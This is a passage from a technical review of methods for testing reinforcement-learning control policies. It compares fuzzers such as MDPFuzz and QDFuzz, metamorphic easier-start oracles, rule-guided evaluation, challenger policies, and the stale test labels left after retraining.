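MDPFuzz computes the density of a state sequence from two Gaussian mixture models, each a sum of bell-shaped distributions. One models single states and the other models pairs of successive states. A low density means that earlier tests contained few similar sequences. In an example from Pang and colleagues, a new sequence has a density of 0.008, below the threshold of 0.01, so MDPFuzz keeps the configuration and updates both models. The density then rises to 0.048, and similar sequences no longer count as unfamiliar. The calculation took 0.25 seconds in their driving task, whereas comparing a sequence with 1,000 earlier ones took 54 seconds.

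Pang and colleagues fuzzed five policies for 12 hours each and found 598 failures in total. They also reported that MDPFuzz found more failures with coverage guidance than without it.

### Removing the coverage guidance

Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found several errors in the published code. In a task where several agents must reach landmarks without colliding, the pool stored a reference to each configuration instead of a copy. The stored configuration changed as the episode ran, so later tests started from the end of an earlier episode. The version without coverage guidance existed for only one task, and it still calculated densities that it didn't use, which removed its speed advantage. Mazouni and colleagues suspect that the original comparison used a baseline like this.

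They corrected the code and repeated the experiment on four tasks, with three runs each. The simpler fuzzer now found more failures in three of the four tasks. Coverage guidance helped only in the driving simulator CARLA. When they left the errors in the landmark task, they got the originally published ranking, which suggests that the errors were present during the original evaluation.

Mazouni and colleagues then rewrote both versions from the published algorithm and ran them on seven tasks. Each run had 5,000 tests, so the time spent calculating densities could not affect the number of failures. The simpler fuzzer still found 175 percent more failures in an aircraft collision-avoidance task and 33 percent more in CARLA. The other five tasks showed no significant difference. In CARLA, coverage guidance did better in one experiment and the simpler fuzzer did better in the other. Each experiment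 had only three runs there, so it is still unclear which method is better in that simulator.

Coverage guidance also more than doubled the total running time in every task except CARLA, where the simulations are slow. Lin and colleagues later switched the guidance off for a walking robot whose configurations consist of 47 numbers, because MDPFuzz needed about 553 seconds to analyse one test.

Mazouni and colleagues tried three thresholds and 20 combinations of the other two parameters, but none made coverage guidance worthwhile. They noticed that most densities were either close to zero or practically infinite. The formula makes this likely because it multiplies hundreds of ratios. Over 300 steps, ratios of 0.9 multiply to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and ratios of 1.1 to about 3 × 10¹². With densities this extreme, moving the threshold from 0.01 to 1 changes very few decisions.

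In the replication, fuzzing found more failures than random testing in six of the seven tasks, with or without coverage guidance. The exception was Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task in which the policy failed in only about 0.5 percent of tests. Mazouni and colleagues ran 4 million evenly spaced tests to see whether the failures were simply scattered. The failures were denser in some areas, especially one corner of the configuration space, so a search should have had an advantage, but neither fuzzer did better than random testing. Of the seven tasks, Lunar Lander was the most like the problem of finding a small high-risk region.

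### Five fuzzers and random testing under one budget

Because of this replication, Kang and colleagues used an updated version of MDPFuzz in their 2026 comparison. They ran it alongside random testing and four other fuzzers:

- CureFuzz trains one network to predict the output of another. The prediction is poor for unfamiliar states, so a large error marks a test as new.
- G-Model uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to produce unusual configurations.
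- SeqDivFuzz stops an episode early if its states look too similar to those of earlier tests.
- QDFuzz looks for tests that are likely to fail and also differ from each other in the behaviour they cause.

The policies had to drive a weak car up a hill (MountainCar), keep a two-legged robot walking over rough ground (BipedalWalker) and drive through city traffic (CARLA). They failed in 1.1, 1.6 and 7.2 percent of random tests, respectively. Each method had five 12-hour runs per task. The table shows the average number of unique crashes, with crashes per 100 tests in brackets. Kang and colleagues count any failure, including a timeout, as a unique crash if it has a new starting state or a new course of events. They excluded failures on tests that a second policy could not solve.

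| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 (0.91) | 8,026 (1.81) | 157 (6.61) |
| MDPFuzz, updated | 5,861 (1.31) | 11,945 (3.32) | 291 (15.19) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 (1.21) | 1,000 (1.14) | 140 (6.33) |
| G-Model | 1,210 (0.49) | 1,050 (1.04) | 188 (7.92) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (1.21) | 97 (1.32) | 77 (3.81) |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 (1.20) | 7,330 (5.56) | 195 (9.02) |

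MDPFuzz found the most crashes in all three tasks, BipedalWalker, MountainCar and CARLA. It found 49 percent more crashes than random testing in BipedalWalker but only 2 percent more in MountainCar. Random testing came second in both of those tasks, ahead of the other four guided methods. Kang and colleagues conclude that guidance becomes more important in complex tasks. In CARLA, three of the five guided methods did find more crashes than random testing, but CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz found fewer.

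The CARLA results also varied widely between runs. The standard deviation was 55 percent of the mean for MDPFuzz and 68 percent for QDFuzz, compared with 4.5 percent for random testing. With five runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for MDPFuzz's average is roughly 90 to 490 crashes, which includes random testing's average of 157. Kang and colleagues report a significant overall lead for MDPFuzz, but their test combines each method's results on all three tasks into one grade. Five runs are too few to establish the ranking on CARLA alone.

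Some of the low counts reflect how a tool handles its pool of starting configurations more than how well it searches. CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz discard configurations aggressively and ran out of them within four hours in MountainCar and eight in BipedalWalker. Kang and colleagues gave each fuzzer 1,000 starting configurations, and CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 crashes in every BipedalWalker run, so it probably dropped each configuration after its first crash.

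### Per hour or per simulation

In BipedalWalker, the best method depends on whether time or the number of tests is limited. MDPFuzz found the most crashes in 12 hours, but QDFuzz found more per 100 tests (5.56, against 3.32 for MDPFuzz). Random testing ran about ten tests per second, so a method that spends even a fifth of a second choosing each test runs far fewer in the same time.

If each simulation took 20 seconds, any method could run about 2,160 tests in 12 hours. At the rates in the table, QDFuzz would find about 120 crashes, MDPFuzz 72 and random testing 39. This assumes that the rates from much longer campaigns also apply to the first 2,160 tests, which nobody has checked. CARLA is already close to this situation, since all six methods completed between about 1,900 and 2,400 tests there, and the ranking is the same by either measure.

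Nejati and colleagues reviewed 14 surrogate-assisted techniques, of which eight were evaluated by running time and only two by the number of simulations. Running time includes the time spent choosing tests, which matters to a tester, but it also depends on the computer. Running times from a fast toy task are weak evidence of how a technique will perform with a slow simulator.

### New failures and replayed ones

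If a search starts from old failures in the training log and keeps returning them, counting simulations does not help. Xu and colleagues checked how many of the failures they found were copies of logged ones, treating two configurations as the same if every number matched to four decimal places.

In the driving task, DreamTest with the genetic algorithm produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 tests, but 33.0 of these were exact replays of failures in the log. That left only 3.8 new failures, compared with 12.2 with ranking. Counting the replays would have made the genetic algorithm look about three times as good as ranking, when it was about a third as good.

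Xu and colleagues suggest that DreamTest's accuracy contributed to the problem. DreamTest correctly gave high scores to the area around a known failure, and the genetic algorithm stayed there. Less accurate surrogates gave noisier scores, which may have let the search move on to other failures.

This result strengthens the doubts about the 42 driving failures Indago's genetic algorithm found per 100 tests. It does not show how many of those failures were replays, because the policies and logs differ. A replay can still show whether an old weakness remains, but a tester can check that by rerunning the log, without a surrogate or a search.

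The rule for new failures is also lenient, because a slightly shifted copy of an old failure counts as new.

### Counting different kinds of failure

As in the Indago studies, Kang and colleagues grouped the failures into clusters, once by starting configuration and once by the behaviour that followed. The table shows the average number of clusters for the two harder tasks.

| Method | BipedalWalker, configurations | BipedalWalker, behaviour | CARLA, configurations | CARLA, behaviour |
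|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz, updated | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| G-Model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| QDFuzz | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

MDPFuzz's 291 CARLA crashes covered only two kinds of behaviour. SeqDivFuzz found about a quarter as many crashes, but they covered more than eight kinds. In BipedalWalker, by contrast, SeqDivFuzz's crashes were among the least varied in behaviour, though their configurations were the most varied. No method led on both kinds of diversity in either task, and random testing did well on behavioural diversity in both.

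Kang and colleagues also report that the sets of crash-causing starting states found by different methods hardly overlapped, and they recommend combining several methods. The recommendation is sensible, but the low overlap is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because two searches over continuous numbers could explore the same high-risk region for hours without producing an identical starting state. In MountainCar, the sets also hardly overlapped, but every method's crashes fell into just two clusters of behaviour.

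The number of clusters used to group failures can change which testing method comes out ahead. Xu and colleagues repeated their count with every number of clusters from 2 to 40. In the driving task with ranking, several rival surrogates reached more clusters than DreamTest when there were few clusters in total, and DreamTest led when there were many. This is partly because no method can reach more than two clusters when only two exist, while with 40, a dozen failures can each fall into a different cluster, so a method that finds more failures has more chances to reach new ones. If a study reports only one number of clusters, its best-scoring method may therefore lead only because of that choice.

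### Failure-based testing and the first failure

In July 2026, Lin and colleagues used a different measure, the number of tests needed to find the first failure. Their method, Prior Random Testing, uses neither rewards nor a surrogate model. It starts where the task should be hardest, then places each new test in the largest gap between earlier ones.

If there is one dimension from 0 to 1 and earlier tests are at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the next test goes at or near 1. That point is 0.3 from the nearest earlier test, while 0.5, the middle of the widest gap between tests, is only 0.2 away. The test after that goes near 0.5. With several dimensions, the method sets one number at a time. It starts with the dimension that has the widest gap, then sets the next number using only earlier tests with a similar value in that dimension.

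This procedure tends to test the ends of each range first, which suits tasks where extreme starts are the hardest. In Mountain Car, the hardest start should be at rest in the middle of the valley. Lin and colleagues therefore fold each range so that its two ends map to the middle.

They tested policies that failed between 56 and 226 times in 100,000 random tests, far less often than Kang and colleagues' policies did. The table shows the number of tests before the first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions. QD is a version of the method Kang and colleagues call QDFuzz.

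| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |
| QD | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |

Prior Random Testing needed 58 to 87 percent fewer tests than random testing. Its advantage over CureFuzz and QD on the humanoid was not statistically significant. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, random testing beat all four other methods.

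The rewards explain much of this. MDPFuzz, CureFuzz and QD use rewards to guide their search, but in Cart Pole every successful episode earns the same reward, so the reward cannot show which successes were close to failing. In Lunar Lander, some harmless starts near the centre earn low rewards and draw the search away from the failures. In Mountain Car, low rewards surround the failures, and MDPFuzz needed only 96 tests.

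However, that figure excludes the 2,000 passing tests that Lin and colleagues gave MDPFuzz and CureFuzz to start from. With these included, MDPFuzz needed about 2,100 tests in Mountain Car, almost as many as random testing. The policy failed 56 times in 100,000 tests, so a tester who ran 2,000 random tests to fill the pool would have a 67 percent chance of finding a failure before fuzzing began. By total time, Prior Random Testing was already faster in Mountain Car, at 2.2 seconds against 4.7.

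MDPFuzz's poor results in Cart Pole are compatible with its first place in Kang and colleagues' comparison, because a fuzzer that is slow to find its first failure can still find thousands once it reaches a region where failures are dense. The two studies also used different policies, and Lin and colleagues kept the coverage guidance except on the humanoid.

Prior Random Testing requires someone to know where the task is hard, which is a weakness. In Mountain Car, the failures lay some distance from the predicted spot, and the method lost much of its advantage. For a driving task described by 66 numbers, a tester might guess that more traffic is harder but not know which arrangements of vehicles are harder.

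Lin and colleagues also measured diversity differently, by how evenly each method spread 10,000 tests over the configuration space, whether the tests failed or not. They estimated the entropy of the tests as

*H* = constant + (*d*/*n*) · Σ log ε(*x*ᵢ),

where *d* is the number of dimensions, *n* the number of tests and ε(*x*ᵢ) twice the distance from test *x*ᵢ to its tenth-nearest neighbour. In Cart Pole, which has four dimensions, Prior Random Testing scored 0.45, random testing 0.21 and QD −4.35. The gap between random testing and QD means that QD's tests were typically about three times closer to their neighbours.

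QD therefore looks like one of the least diverse methods here, although QDFuzz's crashes showed the most varied behaviour in BipedalWalker. Both results can be right, because QD finds a failure and then tests many small changes to it, which may lead to different kinds of fall. This clustering is a serious drawback for a tester who wants to map the high-risk regions. In Cart Pole, QD found many failures but missed a group at the left edge of the space, and Lin and colleagues expect that more tests would hardly have helped.

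## Comparison tests for policies without a formal specification

The failure counts in these comparisons depend on how each study defines failure, usually as a crash, a fall or a timeout. When a controller's requirement is written as a formula, testers can be more precise, because the same formula determines whether each run fails and gives the score that guides the search.

### What a formal requirement gives the search

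Suppose a controller must meet this requirement: after 2 seconds, the error always stays within 0.02. In signal temporal logic, the language behind the speed-limit score described earlier, an engineer writes it as

G[2, *T*] (|*e*(*t*)| ≤ 0.02),

where *e*(*t*) is the error at time *t*, *T* is the end of the run and G stands for "always". The score, or robustness, is the smallest margin left at any moment that counts:

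ρ = min over *t* from 2 to *T* of (0.02 − |*e*(*t*)|).

Here are two invented runs:

| Time | Error, run A | Margin, run A | Error, run B | Margin, run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 0.300 | does not count | 0.250 | does not count |
| 2.0 s | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2.5 s | −0.008 | 0.012 | −0.050 | −0.030 |
| 3.0 s | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| Score | | 0.005 | | −0.030 |

Run A passes with a positive score, and run B fails with a negative one. Run A would still meet the requirement if every error changed by less than 0.005. Fainekos and Pappas proposed graded scores for a closely related logic in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*. Donzé and Maler's *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010) is another early source.

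*Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification* (2015) points out that the score also gives hill climbing a direction, which a pass/fail verdict cannot. Three neighbouring configurations that score 0.012, 0.009 and 0.003 all pass, but the search can continue from the third because it is closest to a violation.

The score has limits too. It depends only on the worst moment, so a run with an error of 0.019 throughout scores the same 0.001 as a run that reaches 0.019 once. The worst moment can also jump as the configuration changes, which can make the score non-smooth. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) gives this as a reason why most falsification tools use search methods that need no derivatives.

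A neural network controller can have formal requirements. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) tests a network that keeps a magnet levitating, on a benchmark with three temporal-logic requirements for how well the magnet follows its target position. Whether such requirements exist depends mostly on the task, and following a target is easy to specify.

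### Why many learned policies have no such requirement

Developers often use reinforcement learning because they can't write down what good behaviour is. Instead, they give the policy a reward, which ranks runs but doesn't set a threshold for acceptable behaviour. In one version of Pac-Man, the policy earns 10 points for a pellet, 200 for a ghost and 500 for finishing the level, and loses 500 for a fatal collision and 1 for every step. A trained policy averages about 1,020 points on a small level, but the reward doesn't determine whether a run with 900 points is a failure.

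Other policies learn from examples of human behaviour. According to *DeepTest* (2017), writing a detailed specification for a self-driving car would essentially mean recreating the logic of a human driver.

Requirements can also conflict. A delivery robot should be quick, save its battery and avoid crowds, but the quickest route may be the most crowded. A developer can balance these aims in a reward without deciding how much delay is too much. Even for the conventional flap controller, nobody had specified how much overshoot was tolerable, so engineers had to judge the curves.

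Without a formal specification, testers rely on crashes, falls and timeouts to identify failures. In the comparison by Kang and colleagues, a two-legged robot passes if it stays upright for 300 steps, however badly it walks. A car in a valley passes if it reaches the hilltop within 200 steps, whether it needs 100 or 199. A robot arm that does its job but wastes energy would also pass this kind of test.

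These checks can also flag a policy for a failure that no policy could have avoided. Software testers use the term "oracle problem" for the difficulty of deciding whether a result is correct. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) lists two alternatives to explicit safety properties: checking whether results change as they should when the input changes, and comparing the policy with another one.

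### An easier start should not cause a failure

A tester who doesn't know the correct result of a test may still know how the results of two tests should be related. This required relationship is called a metamorphic relation. For example, a program that adds two numbers must return the same result for (*a*, *b*) and (*b*, *a*).

DeepTest applied this idea to networks that steer a car from camera images. If a program adds rain to an image, the steering angle should stay about the same. A strict relation, which demands exactly the same angle, produces many false alarms, while a loose one misses real errors. DeepTest ties the tolerance to the network's usual error. If the mean squared error on the original images is 4 square degrees and the chosen multiplier is 5, the relation allows a squared deviation of 20, or about 4.5 degrees. (These numbers are invented.)

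A steering relation checks one action at a time, whereas *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) compares whole episodes. If a policy succeeds from one starting state but fails from an easier one, the policy could have avoided the failure.

In the parking task, suppose the policy parks successfully with cars in slots 3 and 5. The tester then removes only the car in slot 5, and the policy hits the car in slot 3. The parked cars don't move, so the same steering would have worked again. The collision is therefore the policy's fault, and the tester can establish this without defining good parking.

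The same argument works when results vary from run to run. Let *P*(*s*) be the probability that the policy fails from start *s*, and *P*\*(*s*) the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve there. If *t* is easier than *s*, then *P*\*(*t*) ≤ *P*\*(*s*). If the policy nevertheless fails more often from *t*,

*P*(*t*) > *P*(*s*) ≥ *P*\*(*s*) ≥ *P*\*(*t*),

so some other policy would fail less often from *t*.

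Only one of the four possible outcomes of a comparison reveals a fault:

| Harder start | Easier start | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|
| success | success | no fault found |
| success | failure | the policy could have avoided the failure |
| failure | success | nothing, since this is what one would expect |
| failure | failure | nothing, since both starts may be impossible |

A policy that fails everywhere would therefore pass this test. Gross and colleagues point out that, in general, satisfying metamorphic relations is necessary but not sufficient for correctness.

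Eniser and colleagues tried the method on three games. In Highway, a car has to get through traffic on a two-lane road, and removing a car ahead makes the start easier. In a moon-landing game, they lowered the ground to give the lander more time, and for a two-legged robot they smoothed the terrain. Their program collected varied starts by random play. When the policy failed from a start, the program tried up to 500 harder versions of that start and reported a fault if the policy succeeded from any of them.

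Highway is simple enough that the avoidable failures can be computed. With the game's random events fixed, the method found an average of 71.2 of the 79.8 avoidable failures over eight runs. The method can also detect starts where the policy fails only some of the time, by estimating failure probabilities from 50 episodes per start. This version found 553.2 of 588.7 faulty starts.

In the moon-landing game, a separate search showed that at least half of the policy's failures were unavoidable. Counting every crash as a fault would therefore have given at least twice the real number of faults.

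Fixing the random events saves many episodes but slightly changes what the test measures. A driver can make the best decision on average and still crash in a particular sequence of events where another decision would have avoided the crash. This seldom mattered in the moon-landing game, where 98 percent of the faults found with fixed events were also faults according to the 50-episode estimates.

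Errors in the estimates can also produce false alarms. Suppose a policy fails in 10 percent of episodes from one start, which is the best any policy can do, and in 20 percent from every harder version. In 50 episodes from the original start, it would typically fail 5 times. Each harder version has only about a 2 percent chance of producing fewer than 5 failures in its own 50 episodes, but over 500 independent comparisons, this is almost certain to happen at least once. The tester would then report a fault that does not exist. Eniser and colleagues leave proper confidence limits to future work.

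Gross and colleagues used the method on Cart Pole, where they made starts easier by reducing the pole's initial angle, and found more than 100 faults. However, a smaller angle is not always easier. A pole that leans right while swinging back to the left gives the cart more time to react than an upright pole with the same swing, which is already falling. The relation is only as reliable as the tester's judgement of what is easier. Removing a car from traffic may also make driving harder if another driver speeds up in response, but this cannot happen in Highway because the other cars keep a constant speed.

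The change also has to be small. A policy will rarely fail from a start that is much easier than one it can handle, so large changes reveal few faults.

*Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023) presents a way to generate pairs of easier and harder states automatically. The method searches for states *s* and *t* where every move available from *s* has a counterpart from *t*, and the two resulting states form another such pair. Testers then don't have to guess which state is easier, but the method works on planning problems with an explicit model of states and actions, which most simulators don't provide.

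The tests can also take a long time. At 20 seconds per episode, trying 500 harder versions of one start takes almost three hours, and running each of them 50 times takes nearly six days.

### Rules from people and from the policy itself

A tester can also write rules for individual decisions. Eniser and colleagues cite a rule from earlier driving studies that a car should slow down by 25 percent in rain. Such rules take little compute to check, but they can raise false alarms because a different action may be just as good. For comparison, Eniser and colleagues tested the rule that a policy should not change its next action when a start becomes easier. This rule found only 40.3 of the 79.8 avoidable failures in Highway.

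Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, take the rules from the policy's own behaviour. Their method, LEGIBLE, works as follows:

1. Run the policy for 600 episodes and extract simple rules that describe its decisions. One rule for Pac-Man is to avoid going north if there is a wall to the north.
2. Extend each rule by symmetry. The Pac-Man rule becomes four rules, one for each direction.
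3. Run the policy again and force it to obey the extended rules.
4. If the average reward rises significantly, report a weakness. The policy had learned the right decision in one situation but not in its mirror images.

Tappler and colleagues tested policies for six Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks. In Pac-Man, 8 to 16 percent of the extended rules revealed a weakness, compared with at most 4 percent of randomly generated rules. In driving, the random rules did better in three of the five tasks. On the basic highway task, 14 percent of the random rules revealed a weakness, compared with only 5 percent of the extended rules. Up to 5 percent of useless rules can pass a significance threshold of 0.05 by chance, so the result for the extended rules on that task is weak.

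The symmetry may be part of the problem. Tappler and colleagues turned rules for changing to the left lane into rules for changing to the right, and they suggest that their relations may not fit the driving tasks perfectly. Random rules can also expose faults unrelated to symmetry.

Some of the weaknesses were clearly real. On the small Pac-Man level, the best combination of rules raised the average reward from 1,024 to 1,269, whereas doubling the training time left it at about 1,018. But LEGIBLE finds types of bad decision, not the starting configurations that lead to them, so a tester would still need a search to map high-risk regions.

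### Letting a second policy try

As described in the first section, Kang and colleagues count a failure only if a second policy succeeds from the same start. The second policy runs only after a failure, so the check takes much less computation than trying hundreds of harder versions.

For each task, Kang and colleagues chose the most reliable policy available as the second policy. The second policies for the mountain car and the two-legged robot never failed in random tests. Kang and colleagues ran 1,000 random tests on each policy under test. If they ran as many on each second policy, zero failures would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 0.3 percent.

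The check discards more real faults when the two policies tend to fail in the same cases. In city driving, the policy under test failed in 7.2 percent of random tests and the second policy in 2.5 percent. If they failed independently, the check would discard 2.5 percent of the first policy's failures. If the second policy failed only where the first did, the check would discard 35 percent of them (2.5/7.2).

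In random driving tests, Kang and colleagues counted 6.6 percent as failures after the check, down from 7.2 percent before it, so the check probably discarded few failures. It could discard more in a guided search, which concentrates on difficult starts where the second policy is also more likely to fail. Discarding those failures could hide the most dangerous part of the configuration space, so it would be safer to report them separately as unresolved.

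*Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) accepts a test as solvable if at least one of several policies passes it. More policies help only if they have different weaknesses. Suppose each of three policies misses 20 percent of the solvable tests. Together they miss only 0.8 percent if their misses are independent, but still 20 percent if they all miss the same tests. Policies with the same training environment and reward may well share weaknesses, so a tester should choose second policies that learned in different ways, or use a planner for some of the unsolved tests.

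A success by the second policy is much stronger evidence than a failure, because one successful run proves that the starting state was solvable under the same random events. In a noisy simulator, though, that success may be luck, so the tester should run both policies several times.

### A challenger trained on the test data

Crash checks with a second policy still miss behaviour that is merely poor. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, address this with DELTA, which compares the total rewards of two policies. To avoid the cost of training a second policy from scratch, DELTA trains one on the records of earlier tests:

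1. Fuzz the policy under test for crashes and other failures, and record every observation, action and reward.
2. Train a second policy, the challenger, on these records. This is offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed set of data and does not run the simulator.
3. Run both policies from the same start. If the challenger earns more reward, report an optimality issue.
4. Alter promising starts and repeat. DELTA favours starts where the challenger has a large lead, the states are unfamiliar or the two policies behave differently.

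A challenger can beat the policy it learned from. For example, if one recorded episode starts well and ends badly, and another does the opposite, the challenger can learn to combine the good start with the good ending.

The challenger's lead is also a useful objective function. A search for a large lead does not drift towards impossible starts, as a search for low reward alone does, because the challenger cannot do well there either. The published formula for this part of the score is exp(*R*꜀ − *R*ₚ), where *R*꜀ and *R*ₚ are the total rewards of the challenger and the policy under test. In a task where a good run earns over 3,000, a lead of 100 gives a value of about 10⁴³, so the rewards need rescaling before the formula is reused.

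He and colleagues tested five policies. Each run included two hours of fuzzing for failures and two hours of comparison. The tasks were Cart Pole, Mountain Car, swinging up a two-part pendulum (Acrobot), and controlling a one-legged and a two-legged robot (Hopper and Walker2D). The table shows averages over five runs. The last two columns group the policy's behaviour in the reported cases, one using a strict definition of similar behaviour and the other a loose one.

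| Task | Reward, policy under test | Reward, challenger | Reported issues | Groups, strict | Groups, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 495.7 | 496.0 | 106 | 100 | 4 |
| Mountain Car | −129.8 | −128.2 | 3,752 | 4 | 3 |
| Acrobot | −81.3 | −84.2 | 5,450 | 279 | 55 |
| Hopper | 3,162 | 3,204 | 1,739 | 1,030 | 57 |
| Walker2D | 3,926 | 4,004 | 1,543 | 1,506 | 445 |

The tests found an average of 2,518 issues per task, but this number is a poor measure of how bad the policies are, because any lead by the challenger counts as an issue, however small. In Mountain Car, the policy loses one point per step, so reaching the hilltop one step later than the challenger counts. The 3,752 issues in that task fall into three or four kinds of behaviour.

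Acrobot has the most issues, although its challenger is slightly worse on average than the policy under test. Two equally good policies will each do better from some starts, and a fast search can collect thousands of these cases. To judge the count, a tester would also need to know how often and by how much the policy under test beat the challenger. DELTA has a setting for the smallest lead that counts as an issue, but He and colleagues left it at zero in all their experiments.

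Retraining provides better evidence that the issues are useful. He et al. trained each policy further on the episodes the challenger had won, and the average reward rose in all five tasks. For Walker2D, it rose from 3,926 to 4,399. The number of crashes and other failures found in new fuzzing campaigns also fell, from 252 to 105 for Walker2D and from 154 to 106 for Hopper.

DELTA's basic version assumes that both the policy and the environment are deterministic. If either is random, a single comparison can be misleading. For example, if a policy were compared with an exact copy of itself in a noisy simulator, the copy would do better about half the time, and DELTA would report an issue each time it did.

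For noisy environments, He and colleagues run each policy five times from every start and report an issue only if the challenger's rewards are significantly higher. When they tried this on a version of Hopper with random wind, the number of issues fell from 1,739 to 88. Part of the drop is because each comparison takes five times as many episodes. The rest presumably comes from the stricter rule and the different environment. With five runs each, two equally good policies would still produce a false issue from almost 5 percent of starts, so the 88 issues are hard to interpret without knowing how many starts the search tried.

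He and colleagues also argue that a challenger's failure to win confirms that the policy under test is close to optimal. That conclusion is too strong, because the challenger learned only from the policy's own episodes, and BCQ, the training method that found the most issues, is designed to keep to actions similar to those in the data. If the policy never brakes early before a bend, the records contain no example of early braking, and the challenger is unlikely to discover it, though a separately trained policy might. He and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they warn that the challenger may be poorly trained in regions that the earlier fuzzing hardly explored.

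### When a higher reward is not better behaviour

DELTA and LEGIBLE both use the reward to decide which behaviour is better. He and colleagues treat the reward as given, since it is the objective the policy learned to pursue. This works for checking how well training succeeded, but it can't show that the developers chose the wrong objective.

Gross and colleagues describe a spaceship that hits the ground at high speed because its reward puts too much weight on landing quickly. Suppose a landing earns 100 points minus one point per second. The policy under test lands gently after 30 seconds and earns 70, while the challenger lands hard after 20 seconds and earns 80. DELTA would report the gentle landing as an issue, and further training on the challenger's episode would make the policy more dangerous.

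A developer who notices the problem can add a penalty for impact speed and run DELTA again. But this requires someone to think of impact speed first, which is the same difficulty that prevented a complete specification. The easier-start test is less prone to this error because it needs only a failure condition, not a reward. If that condition is a limit on impact speed, the test could reveal an avoidable hard landing even if the reward favoured that landing.

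A tester can also record quantities that the reward leaves out, such as impact speed, energy use or the distance to the nearest obstacle. If the challenger earns more reward but does worse on one of them, a person should look at both runs before anyone retrains the policy.

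## Repeated tests of policies that change

After developers retrain a policy, the earlier test results apply only to the old version. Retraining can remove a high-risk region, move it or create a new one. In the parking example from the first section, more than half of the starts near configuration C ended in a collision at slot 11. If the developers retrain the policy on these collisions, it may park safely from every start near C, or it may collide only when the car starts half a metre further to the left. It may also learn to turn more widely, which avoids the cars beside slot 11 but causes a collision at slot 4, where it used to park safely.

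A surrogate trained on the old results makes the same predictions in all three cases, because its only input is the configuration. It will keep directing the search to slot 11 until someone runs new tests and retrains it.

### How many recorded results go stale

A stale label is a recorded pass or fail that no longer holds because the policy has changed. Training logs contain many stale labels because each entry records how the policy performed at that point in training. Xu and colleagues reran logged configurations with the final policy while evaluating DreamTest, their world-model surrogate. About 2 percent of the labels changed in parking, 8 percent for the walking robot and 10 percent in driving.

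| Task | Configurations rerun | Failure became pass | Pass became failure | Failure rate in the log | Failure rate when rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 71 | 20 | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| Walking robot | 10,658 | 439 | 406 | 7.0% | 6.6% |
| Driving | 5,162 | 227 | 291 | 11.5% | 12.8% |

A change of 2 percent sounds harmless, but nearly all the parking labels are passes. Only 116 of the 4,547 configurations were recorded failures, going by the two failure rates. Of these 116, 71 had become passes, so 61 percent of the recorded failures were out of date. (The full log has 132 failures, but that is the wrong number to divide by, because the reruns covered only part of the log.)

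The final parking policy fails on 65 of the configurations, of which the log records 45 as failures and 20 as passes. A tester who reran only the logged failures would therefore miss almost a third of the current failures. The share missed would be about 57 percent for the walking robot and 44 percent for driving.

Some labels may have changed by chance, because Xu and colleagues ran each configuration only once and results can vary between runs. If chance were the only cause, about as many labels should change in one direction as in the other. The walking robot's counts, 439 and 406, fit this pattern, so its policy may have changed less than the table suggests. The parking counts are far too uneven to be explained by chance alone. In driving, the imbalance is smaller but still unlikely to be due to chance, and the final policy does worse on these roads than the log indicates.

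Stale labels also affect the evaluation of surrogates. With the new parking labels, DreamTest's precision score fell from 0.156 to 0.120, but the score of a random ranking fell from 0.026 to 0.014, so the ratio of DreamTest's score to the random score rose from 6 to almost 9.

At 20 seconds per run, rerunning all 4,547 parking configurations would take about 25 hours. Rerunning only the 116 recorded failures would take 39 minutes, but it would leave the 20 false passes in the data.

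### When old failures predict new ones

Testing a policy from scratch after every change takes a lot of computation. Uesato and colleagues needed 8 million random episodes, or 231 days of processor time, to measure the failure rates of 50 versions of their humanoid policy.

The argument for training a predictor on weaker versions of a policy also supports keeping old failures. If the chance of failure is the difficulty of the configuration multiplied by the weakness of the policy, retraining changes only the weakness and leaves the ranking of configurations the same.

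The invented numbers below show a case where this holds and one where it doesn't. The old policy has a weakness of 0.5, and the new policy in the "improved everywhere" column has a weakness of 0.005. In the last column, retraining has almost removed the failures between parked cars but created new ones where no cars are nearby.

| Starting situation | Share of starts | Difficulty | Old policy's failure rate | New policy, improved everywhere | New policy, failures moved |
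|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot between two parked cars | 10% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.004 | 0.0001 |
| One parked car beside the slot | 30% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| No cars nearby | 60% | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 0.02 |
| All starts | 100% | – | 0.073 | 0.00073 | 0.0123 |

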